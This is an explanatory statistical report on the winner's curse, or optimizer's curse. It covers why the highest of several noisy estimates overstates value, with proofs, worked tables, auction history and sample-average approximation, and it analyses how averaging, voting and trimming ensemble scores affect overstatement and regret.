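# The winner's curse when choosing by trimmed ensembles of noisy value estimates

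## Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

The winner's curse is the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, get less than that estimate. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that the errors on any one option would average to zero over many repeated estimates. It affects anyone who ranks things by imperfect measurements, such as investment projects by forecast profit, web pages by clicks in a trial, job candidates by interview, or statistical models by their score on a test set.

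The highest estimate is too high because of how it is chosen, even if no individual score is biased. One proposed remedy uses an ensemble, a set of estimators that each score every option. The chooser discards the highest scores for each option, averages the rest, and picks the option with the best average. This is appealing because the problem seems to be that some scores are too high, but judging the remedy requires understanding how the choice creates the excess.

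An option's true value is what it is worth on average. The chooser does not know this value, and the option's score is an estimate of it. The winner is the option with the highest score, and the overstatement is the winner's score minus its true value.

### Three options worth nothing

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) starts with a simple case that *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and an analyst scores them with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is as likely to fall below zero as above it, but the highest falls below zero only when all three do, which happens one time in eight. The highest score averages 0.85, so the chooser expects, on average, 0.85 from an option worth zero.

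If the three options all have the same value, whatever it is, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85σ on average. An analyst whose valuation errors have a standard deviation of $10 million should therefore expect the best-looking of three equally good projects to be worth about $8.5 million less than its valuation.

The highest of K independent scores is below a given level only if all K are. If each score has probability F of being below that level, the highest has probability F^K. Differentiating gives the density of the highest score, which is the density of a single score times K·F^(K−1). This factor is below 1 at low levels and above 1 at high ones, so taking the maximum shifts probability from low scores to high ones. For three standard normal scores, the factor passes 1 at a score of about 0.2, and the mean of the highest score is 3/(2√π),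 or about 0.846.

An option can score high because it is good or because the error in its score happened to be positive, and a high score probably reflects some of both. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, describes this as regression to the mean. If an unusually promising project is measured a second time, the second figure will probably be lower. Unusually bad scores tend to be too low, but nobody adopts those projects, so nobody sees them turn out better than expected.

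### The proof

Nothing depends on the normal distribution, or on the options being equally good. Write s(k) for the score of option k and v(k) for its true value. Let w be the winner and let b be the option with the highest true value. Three lines are enough:

s(w) − v(w) ≥ s(w) − v(b), because no option is worth more than b.

s(w) − v(b) ≥ s(b) − v(b), because no option scores higher than w.

E[s(b) − v(b)] = 0, because the score of b is unbiased.

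Here E is the average over the errors, with the true values held fixed. Combining these lines shows that the average overstatement, E[s(w) − v(w)], is at least zero. This is the optimizer's curse theorem. The overstatement arises because the errors help determine which option is w, and an option with a large positive error is more likely to be chosen. The choice of b depends only on the true values, so its errors average out.

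Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, generalise the theorem to any distribution of true values and errors, and add that the average overstatement is strictly positive whenever there is any chance of picking the wrong option. The result holds only on average. In the three-option example, the chosen option still turns out better than estimated in one decision in eight.

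A second route to the result runs through Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The maximum of several numbers is a convex function of them, so

E[max s(k)] ≥ max E[s(k)] = max v(k).

Suppose one option scores +1 when a coin lands heads and −1 when it lands tails, and another does the opposite. Each option's score averages zero, but the higher of the two is always +1. Jensen's inequality is a little stronger than the theorem. The theorem compares the winner's score with the winner's own true value, while the inequality shows that the score is too high on average even compared with the true value of the best option on the list, which is at least as high as the winner's.

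### More options, larger overstatement

With a single option there is no choice to make, so the average overstatement is zero, and it grows as options are added. Measured in standard deviations of one score, for options of equal worth with independent standard normal errors, the average is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten, according to the table that Ben-Haim reprints. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö extend the same calculation to fifteen options, where the average is 1.74.

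The climb slows down, but it never stops. For K options of equal worth the average is at most √(2 log K), where log is the natural logarithm, and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as K becomes very large. The upper limit takes only a few steps to derive. Let M be the largest of the K errors and let λ be any positive number. Jensen's inequality, applied this time to the exponential function, gives

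exp(λ·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)].

The right-hand side cannot exceed the sum of E[exp(λ × error)] over all K options, which for standard normal errors is K·exp(λ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ leaves

E[M] ≤ (log K)/λ + λ/2,

and the choice λ = √(2 log K) makes the right side as small as it can be, namely √(2 log K). The derivation never uses independence, so the limit also holds for correlated errors.

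The formula gives values that are too high for lists of ordinary length. At K = 10 it gives 2.15, while the true average is 1.54. By direct calculation, the true average is about 2.51 at K = 100 and 3.24 at K = 1,000, where the formula gives 3.03 and 3.72. Going from ten candidates to a thousand therefore only roughly doubles the overstatement, because normal errors have thin tails. If the errors have heavier tails, so that very large errors are more common, the largest of K errors grows faster with K. With exponential tails, it grows like log K rather than the square root of log K.

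### Options of unequal worth

Overstatement is greatest when all the options are equally good. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) study the choice among K models on one shared test set and prove that differences in true value can only bring the winner's average score closer to the best true value. A simpler argument applies to the overstatement, which is the winner's error. This error is one of K errors, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them. When all the options are equally good, the winner is the option with the largest error. When some are better than others, true value also affects which option wins, so the winner's error is often not the largest.

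The overstatement shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and standard normal errors, and reported an overstatement of only 0.22 at Δ = 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that column of results to an error in their simulation and corrected the figure to 0.54. At Δ = 2, where adjacent true values are two standard deviations apart and the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time, the overstatement is still 0.21. The old column continues to circulate, including in Ben-Haim's 2019 notes.

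If the errors have a hard limit, the overstatement can disappear. De la Pena and colleagues show that once the leader is ahead by more than twice the largest possible error, no new draw of errors can change which option leads, so selection adds no overstatement. Normal errors have no such limit, so some overstatement remains however large the lead.

Options also differ in how precisely the analyst can measure them, and this matters just as much. If two options are both worth zero and their scores have standard deviations of 1 and 3, each wins half the time. By direct calculation, the winning score is too high by an average of 0.25 when the precise option wins and 2.27 when the noisy one does. Deducting the overall average of 1.26 would therefore overcorrect the precise option's score and undercorrect the noisy one's, each by about 1.

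### Errors common to all options

So far each option's error has been independent of the others. In practice, the estimates for different options often rest on the same inputs. Smith and Winkler mention plans for developing an oil field, which may all use one estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is.

Such an error does not change the ranking. Let c be the part of the error that is common to all options and e(k) the part that belongs to option k alone. Then

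max[v(k) + c + e(k)] = c + max[v(k) + e(k)].

The part of the error common to all options adds the same amount to every score and to the maximum, so it doesn't affect which option scores highest. If it is negative as often as positive, it averages to zero. Only the part that differs between options produces overstatement. De la Pena and colleagues state the same property for their selection premium, the expected gain from waiting for one more observation before choosing. Adding a constant to every option's running total doesn't change the premium.

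A small example in the pages that Ben-Haim reprints shows how much the overstatement depends on the correlation between errors. Two equally good options each have an estimate that is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. The winner's score is therefore too high in 75% of cases and too low in 25%, so the average overstatement is half the fixed amount. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, and the average overstatement is zero. If the errors always disagree, one estimate is always too high and wins, so the overstatement is always the full fixed amount, which is the worst case.

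Suppose the errors are normal and three quarters of their variance is common to all three options in the opening example. The part that differs between options then has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the overstatement falls from 0.85 to 0.42. These overstatements are averages over many decisions. In any one decision, the company with the wrong figure for its oil will still be wrong about the plan it picks, perhaps by a great deal, but it has no reason to expect the error to make the plan look too good.

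The same algebra applies when the error shared by all the scores is biased. If an optimistic analyst adds 0.5 to every score, the ranking doesn't change, but the overstatement rises by exactly 0.5. In Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's example with four options of equal value, the winner's score is too high by 1.53, of which 0.5 comes from the analyst's optimism and 1.03 from selection. With ten options, selection accounts for about 75% of the overstatement.

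Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also tried to measure how much bias and selection each contribute in real decisions. Their data cover 5,610 choices among transport infrastructure projects between 2000 and 2014, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. In these choices the winning estimate tends to be too low, because a low cost estimate helps a project win. Total overruns came to $2.77 billion, and they attribute about 24% of that to systematic bias and the rest to selection. This split depends on their model, because nobody learns what the rejected alternatives would have cost and they had to infer those costs statistically. They warn that the usual shortcut, a regression on the projects that went ahead, tends to attribute too much to bias and too little to selection. If their estimate is roughly right, penalties for over-optimistic forecasters would address the smaller part of the overrun.

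### Overstatement and regret

An inflated estimate and a bad choice are different problems. Regret is what the chooser loses by picking the wrong option. It is calculated from true values, not scores, as the true value of the best option minus the true value of the winner, v(b) − v(w).

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, tie the two together for randomised experiments in which a firm tests several treatments and adopts the one that did best. They need one more quantity, the gap between the winner's score and the best true value, s(w) − v(b). Start from the overstatement, then subtract and add v(b):

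s(w) − v(w) = [v(b) − v(w)] + [s(w) − v(b)].

Overstatement equals regret plus the gap between the winner's score and the best true value. Berman and colleagues call the overstatement the selective winner's curse and the gap the global winner's curse. The identity follows from the definitions, so it holds in every decision, whatever the errors. If the scores are unbiased, the gap is zero or more on average, by Jensen's inequality, so average regret is never larger than average overstatement.

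The table below shows how the parts change for three options at −Δ, 0 and +Δ. The chance of a correct choice and the overstatement come from Smith and Winkler's correction. The regret and the gap are direct calculations for the same set-up.

| Separation Δ | Chance of picking the best option | Overstatement | Regret | Winner's score minus best true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
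| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Overstatement is largest when the options have equal true values, but regret is then zero because every choice is equally good. Regret is also small when the true values are far apart, because the chooser rarely picks the wrong option. It peaks in between, where the values differ enough for a mistake to matter but are close enough that the chooser still makes mistakes.

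The last column also seems to explain the 2006 mistake. Its values match the withdrawn figures at these five separations, which were 0.85, 0.51, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.05. Smith and Winkler say only that the simulation model contained an error. The match suggests that the model subtracted the true value of the best option instead of the winner's. If so, even specialists in this subject can confuse these two terms of the identity.

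The identity shows that a correction can repair an estimate without improving the choice. In the row for Δ = 1, subtracting 0.54 from every score makes the winner's score right on average. But the ranking doesn't change, so the same option wins and the chooser still loses an average of 0.32 by sometimes picking the wrong one. The gap in the last column goes from +0.22 to −0.32. No deduction can make both the overstatement and the gap average zero while there is regret, because the regret is the difference between them. Berman and colleagues observe that the estimates affect regret only by determining which option is selected, so a correction lowers regret only if it sometimes changes which option wins, and does so for the better more than for the worse.

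The repair is still useful. A chooser who has to take one of the options and will never use the score again can ignore the overstatement, but most choosers do use the score again. Berman and colleagues describe a firm that tests variations on a well-tuned product and must decide whether the best of them improves on the existing version by enough to justify switching. The firm compares the winner's score with a figure that was not among the scores it chose from, so an inflated score can lead it to switch when it should keep the existing version.

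*The optimizer's curse*, a July 2026 blog post, gives a similar example from decision trees. An analyst uses estimated payoffs to pick the better of two actions in each of many possible situations, then averages the winning estimates to value the whole tree. Even if every pick is the best available, the tree's value comes out too high because each estimate in the average is the higher of two noisy ones.

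### The auction and the single chooser

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why oil firms had earned so little on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988) retells their reasoning in *The Winner's Curse*. A tract holds the same oil whoever wins it, but each firm relies on its own experts' estimate of the value, and some estimates are far too high and others far too low. Firms with high estimates tend to bid high, so the winner is likely to have overvalued the tract. The engineers noted that a winner might feel fine after beating two or three rivals, and asked "how should he feel if he won against 50 others?" The winner's overestimate tends to grow with the number of bidders, just as the error in the highest estimate grows with K. The model in *On Competitive Bidding*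 later supported their hypothesis and extended it well beyond oil leases.

Thaler separates two versions of the auction curse. In one, the winning bid exceeds the value of the prize, and the winner loses money. In the milder one, the prize is worth less than the winner estimated, so the winner is disappointed but may still make a profit. He reports a classroom experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson that produced the harsher version. Students bid in 48 auctions for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The evidence from the oil fields is more mixed. One study Thaler cites found an average loss on 1,223 Gulf leases. Another, with different assumptions about prices and discount rates, found that the firms would have made a profit, though 12 of the 18 main bidders would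 have earned more by bidding less.

A single chooser estimates the values of many options, whereas the bidders in an auction all estimate the value of one object. The chooser also has no rivals and pays no price that depends on the estimate, so only Thaler's milder version carries over directly. The mathematics is nearly the same, since in both cases someone acts on the highest of several noisy estimates. The auction corresponds to the row of the table in which all true values are equal, because every bidder is estimating the same tract. The remedies differ a good deal, because a bidder must consider how the others will bid and may lose the tract by bidding less. A single chooser can mark down the estimates without anyone reacting.

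This second case has a separate history, which starts in corporate finance. Rasmusen credits Brown (1974, 1978) and Smidt (1979) with observing that forecasts for adopted projects will look over-optimistic because firms do not adopt the projects with low forecasts. In 1984 Harrison and March described "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision-maker gets and the estimate. Thaler illustrates their point with a university department that is hiring. The more candidates it interviews, the better the person it will hire, and the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations.

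A worked example supports his claim. Suppose the candidates' true values vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the interviews add an independent error of the same size. With ten candidates, the winner's score averages 2.18, but the winner's true value averages only 1.09, and the other 1.09 is error. With a hundred candidates, the true value and the error each average 1.77. Regret, the gap in true value between the best candidate and the one the department picks, also rises, from 0.45 to 0.73. So a longer search finds a better candidate on average, but the winner's score overstates that candidate's value by more. Half of the score is error because the true values and the errors have the same spread, and Bayesian corrections start from this kind of information.

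The name "optimizer's curse" comes from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler, who argued that decision analysts had not properly understood the effect. Terminology still varies. Smith and Winkler write of "expected disappointment", Harrison and March write of "surprise", which has the opposite sign, and Ben-Haim uses "regret" for what this report calls the overstatement.

Both patterns occur when an ensemble scores several options. For each option, all J members estimate the same value, as the oil companies all estimated the value of the same tract, and the highest of the J scores is too high for the same reason that the winning company's estimate was. The chooser then compares the K options and takes the one with the best combined score, as Smith and Winkler's analyst does. Trimming discards the highest scores within each option before this comparison.

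## What averaging an ensemble does before the choice is made

The simplest way to use an ensemble is to average all J scores for each option and pick the option with the highest average. Trimming is justified only if it beats this rule. How much averaging helps depends mostly on whether the members' scores share the same errors.

### Shared error and member-specific error

Suppose member j gives option k the score

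s_j(k) = v(k) + g(k) + u_j(k).

Here v(k) is option k's true value, g(k) is the shared error that all members make on that option, and u_j(k) is the member-specific error that member j adds. All these errors have mean zero and are independent of one another and across options. Each member's total error has variance σ², and a fraction ρ of that variance comes from the shared error. Two members have only the shared error in common, so ρ is also the correlation between their errors on the same option.

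Error that the estimators share can change the ranking, unlike the error common to all options in the oil-field example. If five analysts all underestimate the cost of drilling in deep water, only the deep-water plans look better, and one of those plans may be chosen because of it.

A member that scores everything too high by the same amount doesn't affect the ranking, but differences of scale do. If one member's scores range over 100 points and the other four use a range of 10, the first will largely determine the average. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) study panels of learned judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. They put the judges' scores on a common scale before averaging.

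The error in an option's average score is g(k) plus the average of the J member-specific errors. The shared part has variance ρσ² however many members there are. Each member-specific error has variance (1 − ρ)σ², and averaging J independent ones divides this by J. Together they give

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

Afrin and Shihab derive the same formula without splitting the error in two. The variance of the sum of J errors is the sum of J variances, each σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ², where ρ is now the average correlation over all pairs of members. Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average, which is σ²/J when the members are independent and σ² when their errors are identical.

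The formula also shows how many independent members the ensemble is worth. Setting the variance equal to σ² divided by an effective number of members gives

effective number = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

When the correlation between members' errors, ρ, is 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones and ten are equivalent to 1.82. Adding more members never raises the effective number to 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. At ρ = 0.1, five members are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and the limit is 10. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived similar limits for decision-makers who consult several information sources. They found that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly when the sources' errors are positively related.

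In Afrin and Shihab's data, panels of four judges were worth about 1.5 independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1.8. The estimate is uncertain because they measured each judge's error against the score of another learned judge. Independent noise in that reference score looks like an error that all four judges share, so the panels could be worth more than 1.5. If the reference judge makes the same mistakes as the panel, those mistakes don't show up in the comparison, and the panels are worth less.

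### What averaging does to overstatement and regret

With normal errors, an average score behaves just like a single score with a smaller error. The table shows the effect, with σ = 1, for ten options with equal true values and for two options whose true values differ by 0.5. All the figures are direct calculations.

| Ensemble | Effective number | Overstatement, ten equal options | Chance of picking the worse of two | Regret, two options |
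|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 1.54 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.19 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | 2 | 1.09 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Five independent members | 5 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

With ten equal options, the overstatement is 1.54 divided by the square root of the effective number. At ρ = 0.5 it cannot fall below 1.09, and most of the possible reduction comes from the first few added members. Adding the second member reduces the overstatement by 0.21, while adding the sixth through tenth reduces it by only 0.05 in total.

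The better option's average score minus the worse option's is normally distributed, with mean 0.5 and a standard deviation √2 times that of one average's error. The worse option is chosen when this difference is negative. The chance of that falls from 0.36 with one member to 0.21 with five independent members, but only to 0.32 if the five members' errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5.

So averaging improves the choice as well as the estimate, which subtracting a constant from every score cannot do. For normal errors, this holds for any number of options and any true values. Averaging normal errors has the same effect on the odds as shrinking every error by one factor, so take a fixed set of errors e(k) and compare the winner w when they are multiplied by a with the winner w′ when they are multiplied by a smaller number b. Each wins on its own scale:

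v(w) + a·e(w) ≥ v(w′) + a·e(w′)

v(w′) + b·e(w′) ≥ v(w) + b·e(w).

Adding the two lines and cancelling the true values gives (a − b)(e(w) − e(w′)) ≥ 0, so the new winner's error is no larger than the old winner's. The second line then gives v(w′) ≥ v(w). Smaller errors therefore never lead to a worse option or raise average overstatement.

Averaging usually reduces regret by less than it reduces overstatement. In the two-option case, averaging five independent members reduces overstatement by 65%, from 0.53 to 0.18, but regret by only 41%. At ρ = 0.5, overstatement falls by 26% and regret by 10%. A chooser who judges an ensemble by how much it lowers the winning scores will overestimate how much it improves the choices.

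Afrin and Shihab found both effects in an audit of five judges that picked answers to school mathematics problems from up to 32 candidates. Compared with a single judge, averaging all five cut overstatement by 0.107 and raised the share of problems on which the chosen answer was correct by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8). The audit covered only one task, and it left little room for improvement because only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. Afrin and Shihab also tried giving less weight to judges that were noisy or that duplicated others, which in theory makes the average more precise. The gain over plain averaging was 0.8 points, with an interval that included zero.

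They also prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than normal ones, average overstatement is at most √(2V log K), where V is the variance of the error in the average score, and average regret is at most twice that. The overstatement limit has the same form as for a single score but uses a smaller variance, so quadrupling the effective number of scores halves it. The regret limit is twice as large to allow for errors that depend on how good an answer is. When every option's errors average zero, average regret cannot exceed average overstatement, so the smaller limit covers both. The limits are loose, especially for regret. In simulations of 120 combinations of J, ρ and K, overstatement reached at most 56% of its limit and regret at most 12%.

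### Averaging before choosing

These gains depend on averaging the members' scores before choosing an option. Suppose one member scores two options 3 and 1, and another scores them 1 and 3. Averaging first gives both options a score of 2, so the winning score is 2. If each member picks its own winner first, both winning scores are 3, and their average is 3.

The maximum of the averages can never be above the average of the maxima:

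max over k of (1/J) Σ s_j(k) ≤ (1/J) Σ max over k of s_j(k), where the sums run over the members j.

The highest average score is never more than the average of the members' highest scores, because each member's score for the winning option is at most that member's highest score. This holds in every decision and for any kind of error. With ten equally good options and five independent members, the highest average score is too high by 0.69 on average, while the average of the highest scores is too high by 1.54, the same as with one member. If a firm asks each of five analysts what their best project is worth and averages the answers, it gets a steadier figure than one analyst would give, but an equally inflated one. To reduce the inflation, the firm has to collect every analyst's score for every project and average the scores for each project before choosing.

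### Sampled scenarios as an ensemble

The same bias occurs in stochastic optimisation, the branch of operations research that deals with decisions whose costs depend on chance. For example, a haulage company may have to position its trucks before it knows the day's orders, and there are far too many possible combinations of orders to check. Sample average approximation draws n scenarios at random, calculates each possible decision's average cost across them, and picks the decision with the lowest average. Each scenario acts as an ensemble member because it assigns a cost to every decision. Since the aim is to minimise cost rather than maximise value, the lowest average cost tends to be too low.

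Mak, Morton and Wood prove in *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs* (1999) that the lowest sampled cost is, on average, no higher than the true cost of the best decision. They attribute this to "inside information". The optimiser fits its decision to the scenarios in the sample, while a real decision has to hedge against every scenario that could occur.

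They also prove that this bias never grows as the sample gets larger. For an ensemble, the proof starts from the fact that the average of six members equals the average of the six five-member averages formed by leaving out one member at a time. The highest six-member average among the options therefore cannot exceed the mean of the six highest five-member averages, one for each omitted member. Each of those has the same expected value as the highest score from any five members, so adding a sixth member never raises the expected winning score. The argument doesn't require normal errors, and it also works when members share error, provided the members are interchangeable. It concerns the winner's score compared with the best true value, so it doesn't show that the choice itself gets better.

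Mak and colleagues use the bias to check how good a given decision is. Its regret is its expected cost minus the lowest possible expected cost, which is unknown. Sampled optima are too low on average, so subtracting their average instead gives an estimate that is, on average, at least as large as the regret. For a telecommunications network with about 10^70 possible scenarios, they solved 30 separate samples of 1,000 scenarios each, and the sampled optima averaged 9.22. They then tested a decision built from those solutions on 100,000 other scenarios, where its cost averaged 9.98. The estimated upper bound on its regret was therefore 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 1.09 for the regret itself. Some of the 0.76 comes from the downward bias in the sampled optima, so the actual regret may be smaller.

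They got tighter intervals by scoring the decision and the sampled optimum on the same scenarios. A scenario with heavy demand raises the estimated cost of both, and taking the difference cancels that effect, just as an error common to all options doesn't change their ranking. Matching this precision with separate scenarios would have required 17 to 4,100 times as many, depending on which of the four test problems they were solving. With shared scenarios, the upper end of the interval for regret was at most 0.2% of the decision's cost in three of the problems and 8% in the fourth, a telecommunications network. Bayraksan and Morton (2005), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, later justified a simpler procedure that avoids solving about 30 optimisation problems.

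Independent scenarios from the correct distribution have no shared error, so with a fixed list of decisions the bias shrinks to zero as the number of scenarios, n, grows. For ten equally good decisions whose estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ per scenario, the bias is 1.54σ/√n, or about 0.15σ with a hundred scenarios. If the company's model of demand is wrong, all the scenarios share its error, and drawing more of them will not remove it.

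### Votes in place of averages

Members can also vote, each for the option it scores highest, and the option with the most votes wins. Voting ignores margins, so a member that scores one option far above the rest counts no more than a member whose top two scores are nearly equal.

With normal errors, the margins are useful information. If two options are 0.5 apart, a majority vote of five independent members picks the worse one 25% of the time, compared with 21% for averaging (both by direct calculation). Kittler and Alkoot (2003), in *Sum versus vote fusion in multiple classifier systems*, prove for two-way classification that adding scores always beats a majority vote if the members are equally good and their errors are independent and normal.

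In simulations, a majority vote of the members may choose better than their average when errors have heavy tails. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case, with tails so heavy that it has no mean, and the average of five independent Cauchy errors varies as much as a single one. With two options 0.5 apart and Cauchy errors of scale 1, one member picks the worse option 42% of the time, and so does the average of five independent members. A majority vote of the five reduces this to 36%, because a very large error can affect only one vote.

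Voting does not remove shared error. At ρ = 0.5 with normal errors, an ensemble with unlimited members picks the worse of the two options 31% of the time under either rule, because the shared error alone then decides the result. Voting also does not remove overstatement if the chooser quotes the winner's average score. When two options are equally good, the members who vote for the winner are the ones whose errors favoured it. With five independent members, the winner's average score is too high by 0.21 on average after a vote and by 0.25 after choosing on averages.

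### Voting among solutions from subsamples

*Subsampled Ensemble Can Improve Generalization Tail Exponentially* (Qian, Ying and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to stochastic optimisation and machine learning. The basic method draws B random subsamples of k observations from a data set of n, solves the same problem separately on each to form the ensemble, and returns the most frequent solution.

Choosing the most common solution across subsamples limits the influence of extreme observations. One example is the choice of a number θ between 0 and 1 at a cost of zθ, where z is random and symmetric around a mean of 1. The best choice is θ = 0, but sample average approximation picks θ = 1 whenever the sample mean of z is negative. In a sample of n observations, a single one below 1 − n makes the mean negative at least half the time. If z has heavy tails, the chance of failure may therefore fall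 only as a power of n. Any subsample, however, is more likely to have a positive mean than a negative one, so θ = 0 is the most common solution. If each subsample has k observations, an extreme observation appears in only a fraction k/n of the possible subsamples and can change only their votes, however extreme it is.

For a finite list of options, the chance that the method's regret exceeds a chosen amount δ is at most

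K × [4·exp(−α·n/k) + exp(−β·B)],

where α and β are positive and depend on how clearly the most likely solution leads. The chance of a large regret then falls exponentially in n/k, provided B grows along with it. The condition for this is that the solution the method is most likely to find on k observations must have a regret of at most δ, and must be likelier than any solution with a larger regret.

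A lottery shows how the condition can fail. It pays 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 1, so it is worth 1.1 on average, and the alternative always pays 0. With subsamples of five observations, 59% contain no win, so most votes go to the worse option. If the subsamples stay at five, more data makes this mistake more certain, although the plain average of a large data set would favour the lottery. With subsamples of ten, 65% contain a win and the vote favours the lottery. Qian and colleagues also found that the best subsample size depends on the problem. In their tests, subsamples of two observations worked best on one problem and were too small on another. For finite lists they recommend 200 subsamples, each of ten observations or n/200, whichever is larger.

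Votes can also split when many solutions are about equally good, so that each gets only a few. A second version of the method therefore collects candidate solutions from one set of subsamples and scores them all on another. Each subsample in the second set votes for every candidate whose average cost is within a small margin of the lowest, so candidates that are about equally good can all get its vote.

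Qian and colleagues tested the methods on five stochastic optimisation problems with heavy-tailed data, including supply-chain design and portfolio choice. The second version beat sample average approximation on all five. The basic version did slightly worse than sample average approximation on small samples of a linear program with several optimal solutions, where its votes split.

They also trained neural networks on subsamples and compared selecting one network by vote with averaging the predictions of all of them. The noise followed a Pareto-type distribution, whose tails get heavier as its shape parameter falls. Averaging gave better predictions at a shape of 2.1, where the noise still has a finite variance, but voting became the better method as the shape fell towards 1.1. On six real data sets, they compared the second version with a single network trained on all the data. The second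 version made very large errors less likely on three data sets and performed about the same on the other three.

The theorem and these experiments concern the quality of the choice, and the method does not estimate the winner's value. Its advantage is greatest when single observations can be extreme enough to distort an average. Training on smaller subsamples makes each solution more biased, so Qian and colleagues recommend the method mainly for flexible models that already have little bias.

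## What discarding the highest scores does to the winner's estimate

Trimming discards the t highest of each option's J scores and averages the rest. A learning method in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) discards the largest values in this way to reduce overestimation. When errors are normally distributed, though, trimming does little more than subtract the same amount from every option.

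### The trimmed score is the average minus a deduction

Let A be the average of an option's J scores and T the top score. The J scores add up to JA, so the average without the top score is

(JA − T)/(J − 1) = A − (T − A)/(J − 1).

If five members score an option 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, the average is 5 and the top score is 6 above it. The deduction is 6/4 = 1.5, which leaves 3.5, the average of the other four scores. If the chooser discards the t highest scores and H is their average, the trimmed score is

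A − t(H − A)/(J − t).

The deduction depends only on how far apart the scores are. Adding 10 to all five scores raises the average by 10 but leaves the deduction at 1.5.

If the members' errors are independent and normal with equal variance σ², the size of the deduction from discarding the highest scores doesn't indicate whether the average is too high. The covariance between one score and the average of all J scores is σ²/J, because they share only that member's error, which has weight 1/J in the average. The variance of the average is also σ²/J, so the covariance between the average and a score's deviation from it is zero. For normal errors, zero covariance implies independence, so the deduction, which is calculated entirely from these deviations, is independent of the average.

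An option whose average is far too high has, on average, no wider spread of scores than one whose average is too low. Suppose the chooser picks among ten equally good options by the plain average of five independent members, with σ = 1. The winner's average is too high by 0.69. Discarding an option's top score lowers its estimate by an average of 0.29, whether it won or lost. The winner's other four scores are still too high by 0.40 on average, because the option won on the sum of its five errors and most of that excess is spread over all five.

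The trim offset is the average amount by which discarding the highest scores lowers an option's estimate. If the offset is the same for every option, it doesn't affect the ranking. In *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, Liu and Roberts (2026) compare rules for combining repeated noisy evaluations of the same option. Because different rules can converge on different values as the evaluations accumulate, Liu and Roberts require only that the values a rule converges on rank the options in the same order as their true values. An equal shift for every option meets that condition.

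Discarding the highest scores lowers every option's estimate by the same average amount only if the members' errors are equally spread on each option. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on one option and 3 on another, discarding the top of five scores lowers the first option's estimate by 0.29 on average and the second's by 0.87. Trimming then favours the option on which the members agree more closely.

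### Five members, one score discarded

The largest of five independent standard normal errors averages 1.163, so the trim offset for J = 5 and t = 1 is a quarter of that, or 0.291.

The deduction varies from option to option, so it also adds noise. *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics* (Teichroew, 1956) lists the quantities that give the variance of the top score, which is 0.448 for five scores. The covariances of any one ranked score with all J scores, itself included, add up to 1, an identity used by a function in the NAG library of numerical routines. The top score's covariance with the average is therefore 1/5, and the variance of T − A is 0.448 − 0.2 = 0.248. Dividing by 4² gives 0.015 for the variance of the deduction. Adding the average's variance of 0.2 gives 0.215, so the trimmed score has a standard deviation of 0.464, compared with 0.447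 for the plain average. By this measure, discarding one score out of five leaves the equivalent of about 4.6 independent members.

With K equally good options, the average overstatement is then very nearly

0.464 × (average of the largest of K standard normal errors) − 0.291.

The average in brackets is 0.56 for two options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the integral for any rank and any number of errors. The table shows results for this rule and several others. All the figures are direct calculations for five independent members with σ = 1 and options of equal value.

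| Rule | 2 options | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Average without the option's highest score | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Lowest score only | −0.79 | −0.19 | 0.36 |
| Median score | 0.30 | 0.82 | 1.35 |
| Average without the member that scores highest overall | 0.08 | 0.68 | 1.22 |
| Plain average, taking the runner-up | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.96 |

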